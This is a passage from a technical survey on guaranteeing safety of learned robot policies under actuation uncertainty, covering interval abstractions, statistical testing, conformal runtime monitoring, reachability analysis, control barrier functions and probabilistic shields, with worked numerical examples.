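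### Dividing a continuous space into regions

Most robots move through a continuous space, which an engineer can divide into finitely many regions. Gracia and colleagues do this for systems with known equations of motion and an unknown disturbance distribution. For each region, action and sampled disturbance, they calculate the whole area where the robot could end up after starting in that region. The lower limit on the probability of reaching a target region is the share of samples for which this area fits entirely inside the target, minus $\epsilon$. The upper limit is the share for which the area touches the target, plus $\epsilon$.

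For example, suppose a corridor is divided into regions 1 m long and an action moves the robot forward 1 m. In 10% of samples, a gust pushes it another half metre. Without a gust, every starting point in region 1 leads to region 2. With a gust, the robot ends up in region 2 or 3, depending on where it started. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the probability of reaching region 2 is therefore between 0.9 and 1, and that of reaching region 3 is between 0 and 0.1. Smaller regions could narrow these intervals, but more samples would not.

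Smaller regions create another problem, however. The area where the robot could end up rarely fits inside one small region, so most lower limits are 0, while every upper limit is at least $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.004$, the adversary can spread all the probability over 250 regions that still have value 0, wherever they are, so the recursion stays at 0 in much of the space.

Gracia and colleagues add two constraints to prevent this. The first requires the next state to lie, with high probability, where disturbances of a plausible size could take the robot. For the second, they calculate limits for clusters of neighbouring regions that are large enough to contain the whole area. They then follow the four steps in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026): build the automaton, form the product, run the robust recursion, and translate the policy and its bounds back to the continuous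 system.

### A robot with uncertain speed

In one simulated case study, a robot has to satisfy the water, carpet and charger formula in a 1-by-1 square. It chooses among eight headings and always commands a speed of 0.3, but random friction reduces the speed by 0.08 on average. The model has 3,600 regions. With 5,000 disturbance samples, the calculation took about nine minutes, and the lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction probability differed by 0.087 on average over all states. With 100,000 samples, the average gap was 0.003, while an earlier method still had a gap of 0.030 with 10 million samples. The guarantee holds with confidence $1-10^{-9}$.

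The next table shows how much the extra constraints contributed, with the average gap between the bounds in the last three columns:

| System | Regions | Samples | Plain intervals | With disturbance range | With range and clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with eight headings | 3,600 | 5,000 | | 0.135 | 0.087 |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 40,000 | 10 million | | 0.164 | 0.033 |
| Steered robot, strong noise | 74,010 | 1 million | | 0.166 | 0.165 |
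| Steered robot, strong noise | 59,320 | 10 million | 0.870 | | 0.170 |

Plain intervals were nearly useless for the steered robot even with 10 million samples. The clusters helped a lot with the pendulum, but for the steered robot they made almost no difference and increased the time to compute the policy from 22 to 208 minutes.

The guarantee assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent and come from the same distribution as the samples. A motor with a constant, unknown bias violates this assumption, and so does a storm that lasts for a whole run if the samples come from calm days.

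### Sampling whole runs

Sessa, Frick and colleagues (2018), in *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning*, avoid the independence assumption by sampling the disturbances of a whole run as one sequence. The state follows

$$x_{t+1}=A(w_t)\,x_t+B(w_t)\,u_t+c(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the disturbance. $B(w_t)$ can represent a loss of gain and $c(w_t)$ a push. An optimiser searches for a policy that satisfies the formula on every sampled sequence, using yes-or-no variables to encode which parts of the formula hold at which time. The theory of scenario optimisation then limits the probability that the policy violates the formula on a new sequence. The guarantee becomes stronger with more samples and requires no knowledge of the distribution.

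In the wind example, every sampled sequence would have a constant wind, so the policy would not have to prepare for a wind that changes direction. The policy can also adjust its commands during the run based on the disturbances so far. But the robot has to measure those disturbances, the dynamics must have the form above, and the run must have a fixed length. The method designs a new policy instead of checking a cloned one. For an existing policy without a usable model, engineers can bound the satisfaction probability by testing the policy directly.

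### Wider intervals and more dimensions

Badings and Abate show that a guarantee can disappear suddenly. Their simulated vehicle, described by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. One uncertain parameter multiplies the steering command, as a loss of gain would, and another determines how much speed the vehicle keeps from step to step. Both have a true value of 0.85.

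| What the designer knows about both parameters | Possible transitions | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 205 million | 0.996 |
| Between 0.8 and 0.9 | 354 million | 0.995 |
| Between 0.7 and 1.0 | | no useful bound |

In the first two cases, the vehicle succeeded in all 10,000 simulated runs with the true parameters. Badings and Abate attribute the failure in the third case to overly conservative transitions in the model, so this result does not show that the vehicle itself would fail. Smaller regions might restore the guarantee, but the model already has 320,000 of them, and halving their width in all four dimensions would create 16 times as many. With uncertain parameters, building and solving the model took about 24 minutes on a laptop.

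A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, so dividing each into 20 intervals would give $20^{14}$ regions, or about $1.6\times10^{18}$. Jiang and colleagues reduce the computation by solving small parts of the space one after another, but this weakens the guarantee. In their four-cell example, the bound for the start falls from 0.616 to 0.563. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* instead compresses the calculation for several robots that act together.

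These studies compute new policies from their models and do not check networks cloned from demonstrations. Checking a cloned network is harder because it may command different actions at different points in the same region. The adversary must then be allowed to choose among all of those actions, which lowers the bound. For a policy that acts on camera images, the designer would also need a model of the images the camera produces in each region. The designer can keep the problem small by modeling only the position of the robot's hand and treating everything else as a disturbance, but the guarantee then holds only if the uncertainty set contains the actual behavior of the joints and the network.

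## Testing and monitoring a learned policy statistically

An engineer who has no usable model of a robot can still run its policy many times and count the violations. Suppose the policy violates its specification with probability $\epsilon$ or more on each run, independently of the other runs. Then the chance that $N$ runs all pass is at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. If they do all pass, the engineer can exclude a failure rate of $\epsilon$ or more with confidence

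$$1-(1-\epsilon)^N.$$

If a policy completes 59 test runs without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure. In general, showing at this confidence level that the rate is below $\epsilon$ takes roughly $3/\epsilon$ such runs, regardless of the size of the network or the number of state variables.

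The bound applies only to the tested policy under the test conditions. For example, the parcel-inserting robot's 100 runs without a failure at normal speed rule out a failure rate above 3% for that network in that simulator, but two other networks trained in the same way failed far more often. Choosing a policy by its test results also weakens the bound. If a team tests ten policies that each fail 5% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them passes 59 runs in a row. The team should retest the chosen policy on new runs.

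A test in which the policy fails can still bound the failure rate, but it needs more runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities, excludes a 5% failure rate if one of 93 runs fails. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the intervals for slip probabilities, is much looser for rare failures and needs about 1.5 million runs without a failure to exclude a rate of 0.1%.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) includes actuation errors in such a test. A simulated robot must dodge a moving obstacle in a prescribed way while driving to a goal. At every step, the test adds a random error of up to 0.002 m/s to the commanded speed and up to 0.01 rad/s to the turning rate. The robot satisfied the specification in all 50 runs, which gives 92.3% confidence that it does so at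 least 95% of the time.

They then trained a second policy that could change the original controller's commands within the same range, and that policy also passed 50 test runs. This test was necessary because the second policy mostly chose changes near the edge of the range, whereas the first test drew them uniformly. A motor with a constant bias would need its own test for the same reason.

Comparing two policies can take even more runs. If one succeeds 45% of the time and the other 55%, a conventional test at the 5% level needs about 300 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An engineer who checks after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good will too often find differences that do not exist. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) therefore develops a test for imitation-learned policies that allows early stopping.

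*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) is about how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. One way is to run some scenes both in reality and in simulation, then correct the simulated success rate by the average difference. Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of scenes in both. With 50 real runs alone, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. If the real and simulated outcomes match in 90% of scenes, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If they match in only 80%, it is 6.3 points, which is worse than using the real runs alone.

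### Predicting a violation during a run

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, point out that even a system certified at 99.9% may meet one of the remaining cases in operation. They recommend checking each run while it is in progress as well. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes this possible with any trajectory predictor, even a poor one:

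1. Train a network to predict the rest of a run from its first $t$ steps.
2. Collect $K$ new runs of the policy, called calibration runs. For each run $i$, compute the robustness margin $\hat\rho_i$ of the predicted run and the margin $\rho_i$ of the actual run. Record the error $R_i=\hat\rho_i-\rho_i$, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose an allowed error probability $\delta$. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and let $C$ be the one in position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$.
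4. In operation, predict the margin $\hat\rho$ after $t$ steps, and issue a warning if $\hat\rho-C$ is negative.

With 99 calibration runs and $\delta=0.05$, $C$ is the 95th smallest error. If $C$ is 0.2 m, a car with a predicted margin of 0.15 m gets a warning, but one with a margin of 0.3 m does not.

The proof relies on ranks. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places in the sorted list of all the errors. The new error is therefore at most $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which means that

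$$\Pr(\rho \ge \hat\rho - C)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This probability is called the coverage. A finite $C$ requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ calibration runs, or 19 for $\delta=0.05$.

That is fewer than the 59 runs in the earlier test because the guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for 99 runs and 0.7 points for 999. To have confidence $1-\beta$ that the coverage is at least $1-\delta$ for the set actually collected, the engineer can calibrate at $1-\delta+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}$ instead of $1-\delta$. With $\beta=\delta=0.05$, this raises the calibration level from 95% to 98.9% for 999 runs, and it gives no finite bound for fewer than about 640 runs.

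Under the guarantee, the probability that a run violates the specification without a warning is at most $\delta$. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If the policy violates the specification in only 3% of runs, a monitor that never issues a warning meets the guarantee at $\delta=0.05$. At the same $\delta$, if only a fifth of runs pass without a warning, up to a quarter of those may be violations.

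The same calculation can check a policy before deployment if the engineer leaves out the predictor and uses $R_i=-\rho_i$. Lindemann and colleagues do this for a neural network that balances a pole on a cart for 228 steps. At 95% coverage, the lower bound on the margin averaged 0.113 over repeated calibrations. The pole therefore stayed within about 0.09 radians of upright, while the specification allowed 0.2.

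A monitor usually checks more than once per run, and each check is another chance to miss a violation. Even a bound that holds at 90% of random moments may fail at some moment in every run. To cover all the checks together, the engineer can record the largest error in each calibration run across all the monitor's check times. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) compares calibration per episode with calibration at random times for a monitor that works from camera images.

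### When operation differs from calibration

Calibration runs often come from a simulator or from a robot with healthy motors. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of runs in calibration and in operation, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. One such event is that the bound holds, so coverage can fall by up to $d$. To keep a coverage of $1-\delta$, the engineer has to calibrate at $1-\delta+d$. For 95% coverage with $d=0.03$, the engineer has to calibrate at 98%, which requires at least 49 runs instead of 19. If $d$ is 0.05 or more, calibration can't give a useful bound with 95% coverage.

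Small differences per step can add up to a large $d$. Suppose the motors drop each command with probability 0.001 in operation but never did so during calibration. If everything else is the same, a run in operation matches a calibration run until the first dropped command. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one dropped command is $1-0.999^{200}\approx0.18$, so $d$ can be as large as 0.18. The same limit applies to any change that shifts the next-state distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation at every step. A 95% guarantee can disappear after 52 steps, about five seconds at ten steps per second.

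Total variation also ignores the size of a change. If the simulator and the real robot are both deterministic, a tiny constant bias makes every real run differ from the simulated one, so $d=1$ even if the bias is harmless. Lindemann and colleagues mention versions of conformal prediction that use Wasserstein distances, which account for how far the outcomes move.

The engineer only needs to limit the shift in the prediction errors, which can never exceed the shift in the runs and is often much smaller. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, show this for the altitude of a simulated F-16 aircraft. They take one recorded flight and add independent noise at every time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for operation. Over the whole flight, the two distributions differ by roughly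 0.7 in total variation, which would rule out any bound at the 80% coverage they wanted. The errors in the predicted margin differ by only an estimated 0.142, so they could calibrate at about 94%. Their method then reached the required coverage in operation, while the standard method fell short.

### A robot arm and a displaced box

Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated Franka arm that picks up a small box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target. The specification requires the box to reach both places and to move slowly near the inspector. In operation, the range of the box's starting positions shifted by 1 cm in each of two directions, which alone gives a total variation distance of about 0.10 between the runs.

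The monitor observed the first 400 time steps and predicted the other 516. It used 1,500 calibration runs and had a target coverage of 80%. The estimated shift in the prediction errors was 0.051, so the robust method calibrated at about 85%. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with 200 test runs each and plotted the coverage as histograms.

A second version of the monitor gives a separate bound for each predicate at each future time, so an operator can see which requirement is at risk and when. It is more cautious than the first version, and its coverage exceeded 80%. An earlier method divided the allowed error probability among the time steps. With 13 predicted steps, that method could not have given a bound for a shift of 0.015 or more, and the estimated shift was 0.076. Zhao and colleagues avoid the division by scaling the errors at different times to similar sizes and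 recording only the largest one in each run.

The experiment provides limited evidence about faulty motors because it changed only the starting position of the box, used a controller supplied with the simulator rather than a learned one, and left out runs in which the grasp failed. The shift estimate also used 800 runs from each distribution, and an engineer with 800 runs from the real robot could calibrate on those instead. Zhao and colleagues made the estimate to validate their method, and suggest treating the permitted shift as a tuning parameter in practice, which makes the guarantee depend on an unmeasured number. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about space as well as time, but it also assumes a known limit on the shift.

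### Reweighting the calibration runs

If some conditions are more common in operation than in calibration, an engineer can give runs under those conditions more weight when computing $C$. The ideal weight of a run is its probability density in operation divided by its density in calibration. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to the related problem of learning an STL formula that classifies runs. They estimate the weights by comparing each run's distances to its nearest neighbours in the two data sets.

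The coverage guarantee requires the ideal weights, not estimates. Very uneven weights also make the result unreliable, which Wang and colleagues measure by the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 runs have a weight of 50 and the others have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is only 39. In experiments on ship data and on a robot that puts a block into a basket, the formula was first refined with data from operation. After that, weighted and standard calibration gave nearly the same results, so the experiments provide little evidence that the weights themselves help.

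Reweighting the calibration runs suits a monitor if only the starting conditions change, as with the displaced box. A motor fault can change how a run continues after the same first 400 steps, and reweighting does not correct for that. If no commands were dropped during calibration, there are also no runs with dropped commands to weight more heavily.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no model of the shift. It adjusts the error level after every prediction by

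$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A failed bound makes the next one more cautious. In the long run, the share of failures approaches $\delta$, but many of them may come together just after a motor breaks. The method also needs to see the true outcome soon after each prediction, so it suits forecasts of the next few steps better than forecasts of a whole run.

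The robot's own behaviour can cause a distribution shift too. In *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) predict how people or vehicles near a robot will move, assuming that the robot does not affect these movements. A pedestrian who steps back when the robot speeds up violates this assumption. Retraining the policy, or letting a warning change its actions, can also cause a shift, so an engineer who does either should collect new calibration runs.

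### Reachability analysis and falsification

A policy can pass a statistical check even if it fails in some cases. Reachability analysis can sometimes prove that the policy never fails within a given set of starting states and disturbances, while falsification is a search for a failure.

| Method | What a result proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test runs | The failure rate is below $\epsilon$, with a stated confidence | Independent runs under operating conditions |
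| Conformal prediction | At most a share $\delta$ of runs are missed violations, averaged over calibration sets | The same distribution in calibration and operation |
| Robust conformal prediction | The same, for any shift up to $d$ | A correct limit $d$, smaller than $\delta$ |
| Reachability analysis | No run in the model violates the specification | A correct model and uncertainty set |
| Falsification | A violation exists, if the search finds one | An accurate simulator, if the violation is to occur on the real robot |

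A common form of reachability analysis computes a region containing every state the robot could be in after each step. If no region overlaps an unsafe area, the robot is safe for the steps analyzed. These regions can be much larger than the set of states the robot can actually reach. For example, suppose the unstable car, $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, has a network that commands $u_t=-0.2x_t$ and motor errors of at most 0.01 m per step. As in the tube example, a car that starts within 0.1 m of the path stays there. An analysis that bounds the network and the dynamics separately ignores that the command opposes the deviation. It computes a bound of $1.1\times0.1+0.2\times0.1+0.01=0.14$ m for the first step, and by step 6 its region extends past the edge of the road, 0.5 m away.

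More recent tools reduce this error by approximating the network with a polynomial, which preserves the relation between the state and the command. According to Manganaris and colleagues, these methods have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks, but current robot policies often use transformers or diffusion models, which researchers have only begun to verify.

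Most of these tools check whether a robot reaches one region and avoids another. Manganaris and colleagues describe an extension to STL that tests many starting states and limits how fast the margin can change between them. If the smallest margin found is 0.1 and the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of state, each test covers the states within 0.01 of it in every direction. Covering two state variables that each range from 0 to 1 then takes 2,500 tests, but covering the 14 variables of a seven-joint arm takes about $6\times10^{23}$.

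Another form, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats the disturbance as an opponent and computes the states from which the controller can win. On a grid, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can approximate the solution without a grid, but an approximation error may make an unsafe state look safe.

Falsification scales better because it needs only one counterexample. An optimiser or a reinforcement learning agent changes the starting state or the disturbances to lower the robustness margin, and stops when the margin becomes negative. If the search finds no counterexample, the engineer learns little about the failure rate, because the search does not sample disturbances with the frequencies they have in operation.

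Random testing and falsification can give opposite results for the cloned driver that never reacts to deviations. The specification is to stay on the road for 19 steps, and the motors add an error of up to 0.01 m at each step. If the errors are independent and uniform, the deviation at step 19 has a standard deviation of about 0.08 m, so the car almost never reaches the edge at 0.5 m and would very likely pass 2,995 test runs. A falsifier soon finds a violation, because every push in the same direction lowers the margin, and 19 full pushes take the car off the road. Both results are correct, but a motor with a constant bias produces the falsifier's sequence, which the random test almost never draws.

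## Correcting unsafe actions while the system runs

A warning prevents a violation only if something acts on it, which a safety filter does automatically. The filter sits between the learned policy and the motors. It passes on the policy's action if that action is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe one. This works without retraining the policy, but it requires a test for whether an action is safe.

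The filter has to intervene while a safe action still exists, so checking the distance to danger is not enough. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a wall 5 m away and needs 10 m to stop. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a number that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Let $f(s,a)$ be the next state. In the discrete-time version that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use, every state in the safe set must have at least one available action with

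$$h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is not a discount factor but the largest share of $h$ that the robot may lose in one step. If every executed action meets the condition, then $h(s_t)\ge(1-\gamma)^t h(s_0)$, so a run that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The filter executes

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \|a-\pi(s)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(s,a))\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s).$$

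With a small $\gamma$, it intervenes early and gradually. With $\gamma=1$, it only checks that the next state is still in the set.

For the car and the wall, a suitable $h$ is the car's distance to the wall minus its stopping distance, which is 5 − 10 = −5. More generally, $h(s)$ can be the largest margin for "always safe" that any controller could achieve from $s$. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute this value for systems with few state variables.

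### A margin for actuation error

The argument assumes that the motors execute the filtered action. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists actuator dynamics, delay, quantisation, saturation and noise as reasons why they may not. Suppose the motors execute $a+e$ with $\|e\|\le w$, and the next value of $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of action. Then

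$$h(f(s,a+e)) \ge h(f(s,a)) - Lw.$$

The executed action therefore meets the original condition if the commanded action meets a tighter one:

$$h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + Lw.$$

For the unstable car, $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, suppose the edge of the road is 0.5 m from the path. Let $h(x)=0.5-|x|$, so $L=1$, and let $\gamma=0.5$ and $w=0.02$ m. The car is at $x=0.4$, where $h=0.1$, and a cloned policy that never reacts sets $u=0$.

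- The nominal filter requires a next value of at least 0.05. The model predicts $x=0.44$ and $h=0.06$, so the filter accepts the action. If the motors push the car 0.02 m outwards, $h$ drops to 0.04, which breaks the condition.
- The tightened filter requires 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 and rejects the action. The nearest safe command is $u=-0.01$, which gives $x=0.43$ and $h=0.07$. After the worst push, $h$ is 0.05, as required.

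Without the extra margin, such errors can push the car out of the safe set, but only by a limited amount if the filter can still meet its condition outside the set. Since $h_{t+1}\ge(1-\gamma)h_t-Lw$, $h$ never falls below $-Lw/\gamma$, which for the car is 0.04 m past the edge. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves a similar result in continuous time, where the system stays in the original safe set if actuation errors are small and in an enlarged set if they are larger.

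Errors in the dynamics model also require a margin. If the predicted next state is wrong by at most $\delta$ and $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit change in state, the designer adds a margin of $L_h\delta$.

### When the correction goes through the faulty motor

The margin $Lw$ covers both the original action and the correction as long as the error stays below $w$. But a loss of gain makes the error grow with the command, so the largest corrections have the largest errors.

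Suppose the car is at $x=0.45$ and has no other errors. The nominal filter requires $h\ge0.025$, so the next deviation may be at most 0.475 m. Without steering it would be 0.495 m, so the filter commands −0.02. If the motors deliver only half of that, the car ends up at 0.485 m and violates the condition. A filter designed for any gain between 0.5 and 1 commands −0.04 instead, and the car ends up between 0.455 and 0.475 m. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) develops filters for errors in which the executed input lies between two known multiples of the command. If the gain can be zero, no command is guaranteed to help, and the robot needs a second actuator or has to stay where it is safe without the first.

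### When no action qualifies

With the error of up to 0.02 m restored, the tightened filter requires $h\ge0.045$ at $x=0.45$. Meeting this takes a correction of 0.04 m, so a car that can steer only 0.03 m per step falls 0.01 m short. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) calculates this kind of shortfall as a signed reserve, which shows whether a safe input exists at each moment. In a simulated test with a torque limit of 1.18 N·m, the reserve stayed positive at all 16 extreme combinations of the uncertain parameters but fell as low as 0.007 N·m.

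The car was already beyond recovery at $x=0.45$. Beyond 0.3 m, the deviation grows by more than 0.03 m per step, so full steering cannot stop it even with exact motors. The function $0.5-|x|$ is therefore not a control barrier function for this car. With pushes of up to 0.02 m, only 0.01 m of steering remains to oppose the growth, which is enough up to $|x|=0.1$. With $h(x)=0.1-|x|$, a safe action always exists. At the boundary, the filter commands the full 0.03 m, whereas the expert would command only 0.02 m. The filter can therefore keep the car on the road under the constant pushes that drove the expert off it, but it confines the car to a narrow band.

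In practice, $h$ is often an approximation, so a filter needs a fallback. Nakamura and colleagues' filter switches to a separate policy trained only for safety. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses a stopping motion instead. Before each short movement, it checks that the robot could still stop safely after that movement. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed. This guarantees a fallback at every step if the errors stay within the assumed limits and standing still is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft.

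### Shields for finite models

In a model with finitely many states, a filter can work with probabilities directly. Such a filter is called a shield. Let $V(s')$ be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$. A threshold shield blocks action $a$ if

$$\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') > \theta.$$

The designer accounts for random slips by replacing $p$ with the effective transition probabilities $p_K$. The specification can include a deadline, because a robot that misses it does so at a definite moment.

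Suppose the courier must meet its whole specification with a violation probability of at most 15%, and each move on the edge row causes a fall with probability 5%. As before, two moves of route B carry this risk, and slips elsewhere are harmless. Taking one step forward along the edge and then the detour involves three risky moves, with a total risk of 14.3%, so a shield with $\theta=0.15$ permits the step. By the same calculation, the shield permits another step in the next cell and in each one after it. A policy can therefore follow the whole edge row and fall in 40% of runs without the shield ever blocking it.

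*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a violation budget. The courier robot starts with a budget of $y=0.15$. A risky move uses 0.05 and leaves $(0.15-0.05)/0.95\approx0.105$ if the robot does not fall. The detour needs 0.0975, so the robot can still take it. A second step along the edge would leave only 0.058, so the shield blocks it.

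If the slip probability is uncertain, their shield uses the worst value in the uncertainty set. The next table uses the upper limits calculated earlier from test moves with 5% slips.

| Slip probability on the edge row | Lowest achievable violation probability | Steps allowed along the edge before the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All ten, with no detour needed |
| 5%, known exactly | 9.8% | 1 |
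| At most 6.4% (10,000 test moves) | 12.4% | 0 |
| At most 18.6% (100 test moves) | 33.7% | No shield can meet the 15% limit |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated tasks. In a slippery version of Pacman, they could not build a robust shield when they had too few samples. When they could, the policy met the required probability, and its reward rose with more samples. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the requirement with small and moderate samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is the main support for the robust shields.

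Even with exact probabilities, a shield may have to block a safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can work carefully or take a shortcut that always breaks something, and at most half of all runs may end in breakage. A safe policy can therefore take the shortcut in one room but not in both. When the robot is in the first room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. Permitting both shortcuts would allow every run to end in breakage, but blocking either one would interfere with a safe policy that takes only that shortcut.

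The budget method avoids this dilemma by requiring the policy to divide its remaining budget among the possible next states before the outcome is known. A cloned policy outputs only actions, so the designer would have to supply a rule for dividing the budget.

When no action meets the required probability of safety, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one. The robot can then continue, but that probability is no longer guaranteed.

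### Delay shrinks the choice

If commands take effect $m$ steps late, a filter has to judge each action by the state in which the motors will execute it. Errors accumulate in the meantime. For the unstable car with a delay of three steps and errors of up to 0.02 m, the margin grows from 0.02 m to

$$0.02\,(1+1.1+1.1^2+1.1^3)\approx0.093\text{ m}.$$

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for systems whose observations arrive late. Because of the delay, the shields choose actions several steps ahead and keep track of the ones still pending. In a grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. As the delay rose from 0 to 3 steps, the average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8 treasures per 2,000 steps, and the number of interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0. In a driving simulator, longer delays made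 the shield brake earlier, and the car avoided collisions in every case tested.

### From "always safe" to sequences of tasks

A fixed safe set can express "always", but "eventually" requires progress. A barrier function that changes with time can enforce both. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a robot on a line that starts at $x=-2$ and must satisfy

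$$G_{[0,10]}(x\ge-4)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,5]}(x\ge0).$$

The first part gives the barrier $x+4$ and the second gives $x+5-t$. The second barrier's boundary starts at −5 and moves right by 1 per step, so it reaches 0 at the deadline. The filter keeps a smooth version of the smaller barrier non-negative by requiring

$$h(f(x,u),t+1)\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x,t).$$

After time 5, it drops the second barrier, which would otherwise keep pushing the robot to the right. For "until", the designer picks a time by which the second condition must hold and enforces the first condition up to then. A sequence of tasks becomes a series of such barriers. To allow for actuation error, the designer can add $Lw$ to the right-hand side as before.

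Zhao and colleagues tested this on four simulated rover missions, with 20 trials each. They generated commands by sampling many possible plans, then corrected the result with the filter. With actuator limits, every completed trial satisfied its STL formula. One trial of the first mission stopped because no permitted command existed, and the 100% success rate for that mission excludes it. In the hardest mission, with 13 obstacles, the best competing method succeeded in 60% of trials. The new method needed 18 seconds of computation for this 10-second mission, while that competing method needed more than 1,000.

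These tests used known dynamics and no learned policy. The filter also replaces $h$ with a linear approximation, so the formal guarantee does not apply to the tested version. An appendix restores the guarantee by raising the required value to cover the approximation error, the same method used for the actuation margin. The paper leaves uncertain dynamics to future work.

### Safe but stuck

Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round obstacle, and its policy always heads straight for the goal. At the obstacle, the filter removes the forward motion, which is the entire command, so the robot stops. Because the state no longer changes, a policy without memory repeats the same command and the robot never moves again. This satisfies "always safe" but violates "eventually at the goal". *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues,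 2026) shows that filters can also cause endless loops. In the paper's simulations, tuning a linear controller together with its filter removed some of the unwanted resting points.

A correction can also cause problems for a policy learned from demonstrations by taking it to states that the demonstrations do not cover. Römer and colleagues measured this effect on diffusion policies in three simulated tasks with an object moving across the tabletop. They compared a barrier-function filter with their own filter, which slows or stops the arm along its intended path but never pushes it sideways. The table gives success rates over 100 runs per task.

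| Controller | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| New controller, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Braking, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking itself barely lowered the average, but the controller it requires lowered it from 91% to 70%. Römer and colleagues attribute this drop to small inaccuracies in converting hand movements into joint movements.

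The barrier-function filter did better on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, but succeeded in only 43% of runs, compared with 80% for braking and 77% without a filter. In the recorded paths, it often pushed the arm into unfamiliar states from which the policy struggled to recover. Braking avoids this partly because the policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not make these inputs unfamiliar.

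Across all the real-world tests, including those with a vision-language-action model, the unfiltered policies finished the task in 79% of runs but violated the safety limits in every run. With braking, they finished the task in 80% of runs and never violated the limits. However, braking suits obstacles that move away. If a person leaves a box in the arm's path, the arm waits until somebody removes it.

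A filter can also raise task success if the violations themselves cause failures. Nakamura and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on good and bad demonstrations of lifting an open bag of sweets. They learned $h$ from camera images that people had labelled as "spilled" or "not spilled". An ordinary classifier changes abruptly at the boundary, so it gives the filter little information about which actions are safer until a spill is imminent. They therefore trained $h$ to change smoothly, and they included the task policy's own actions in the training data. Each method had 60 trials:

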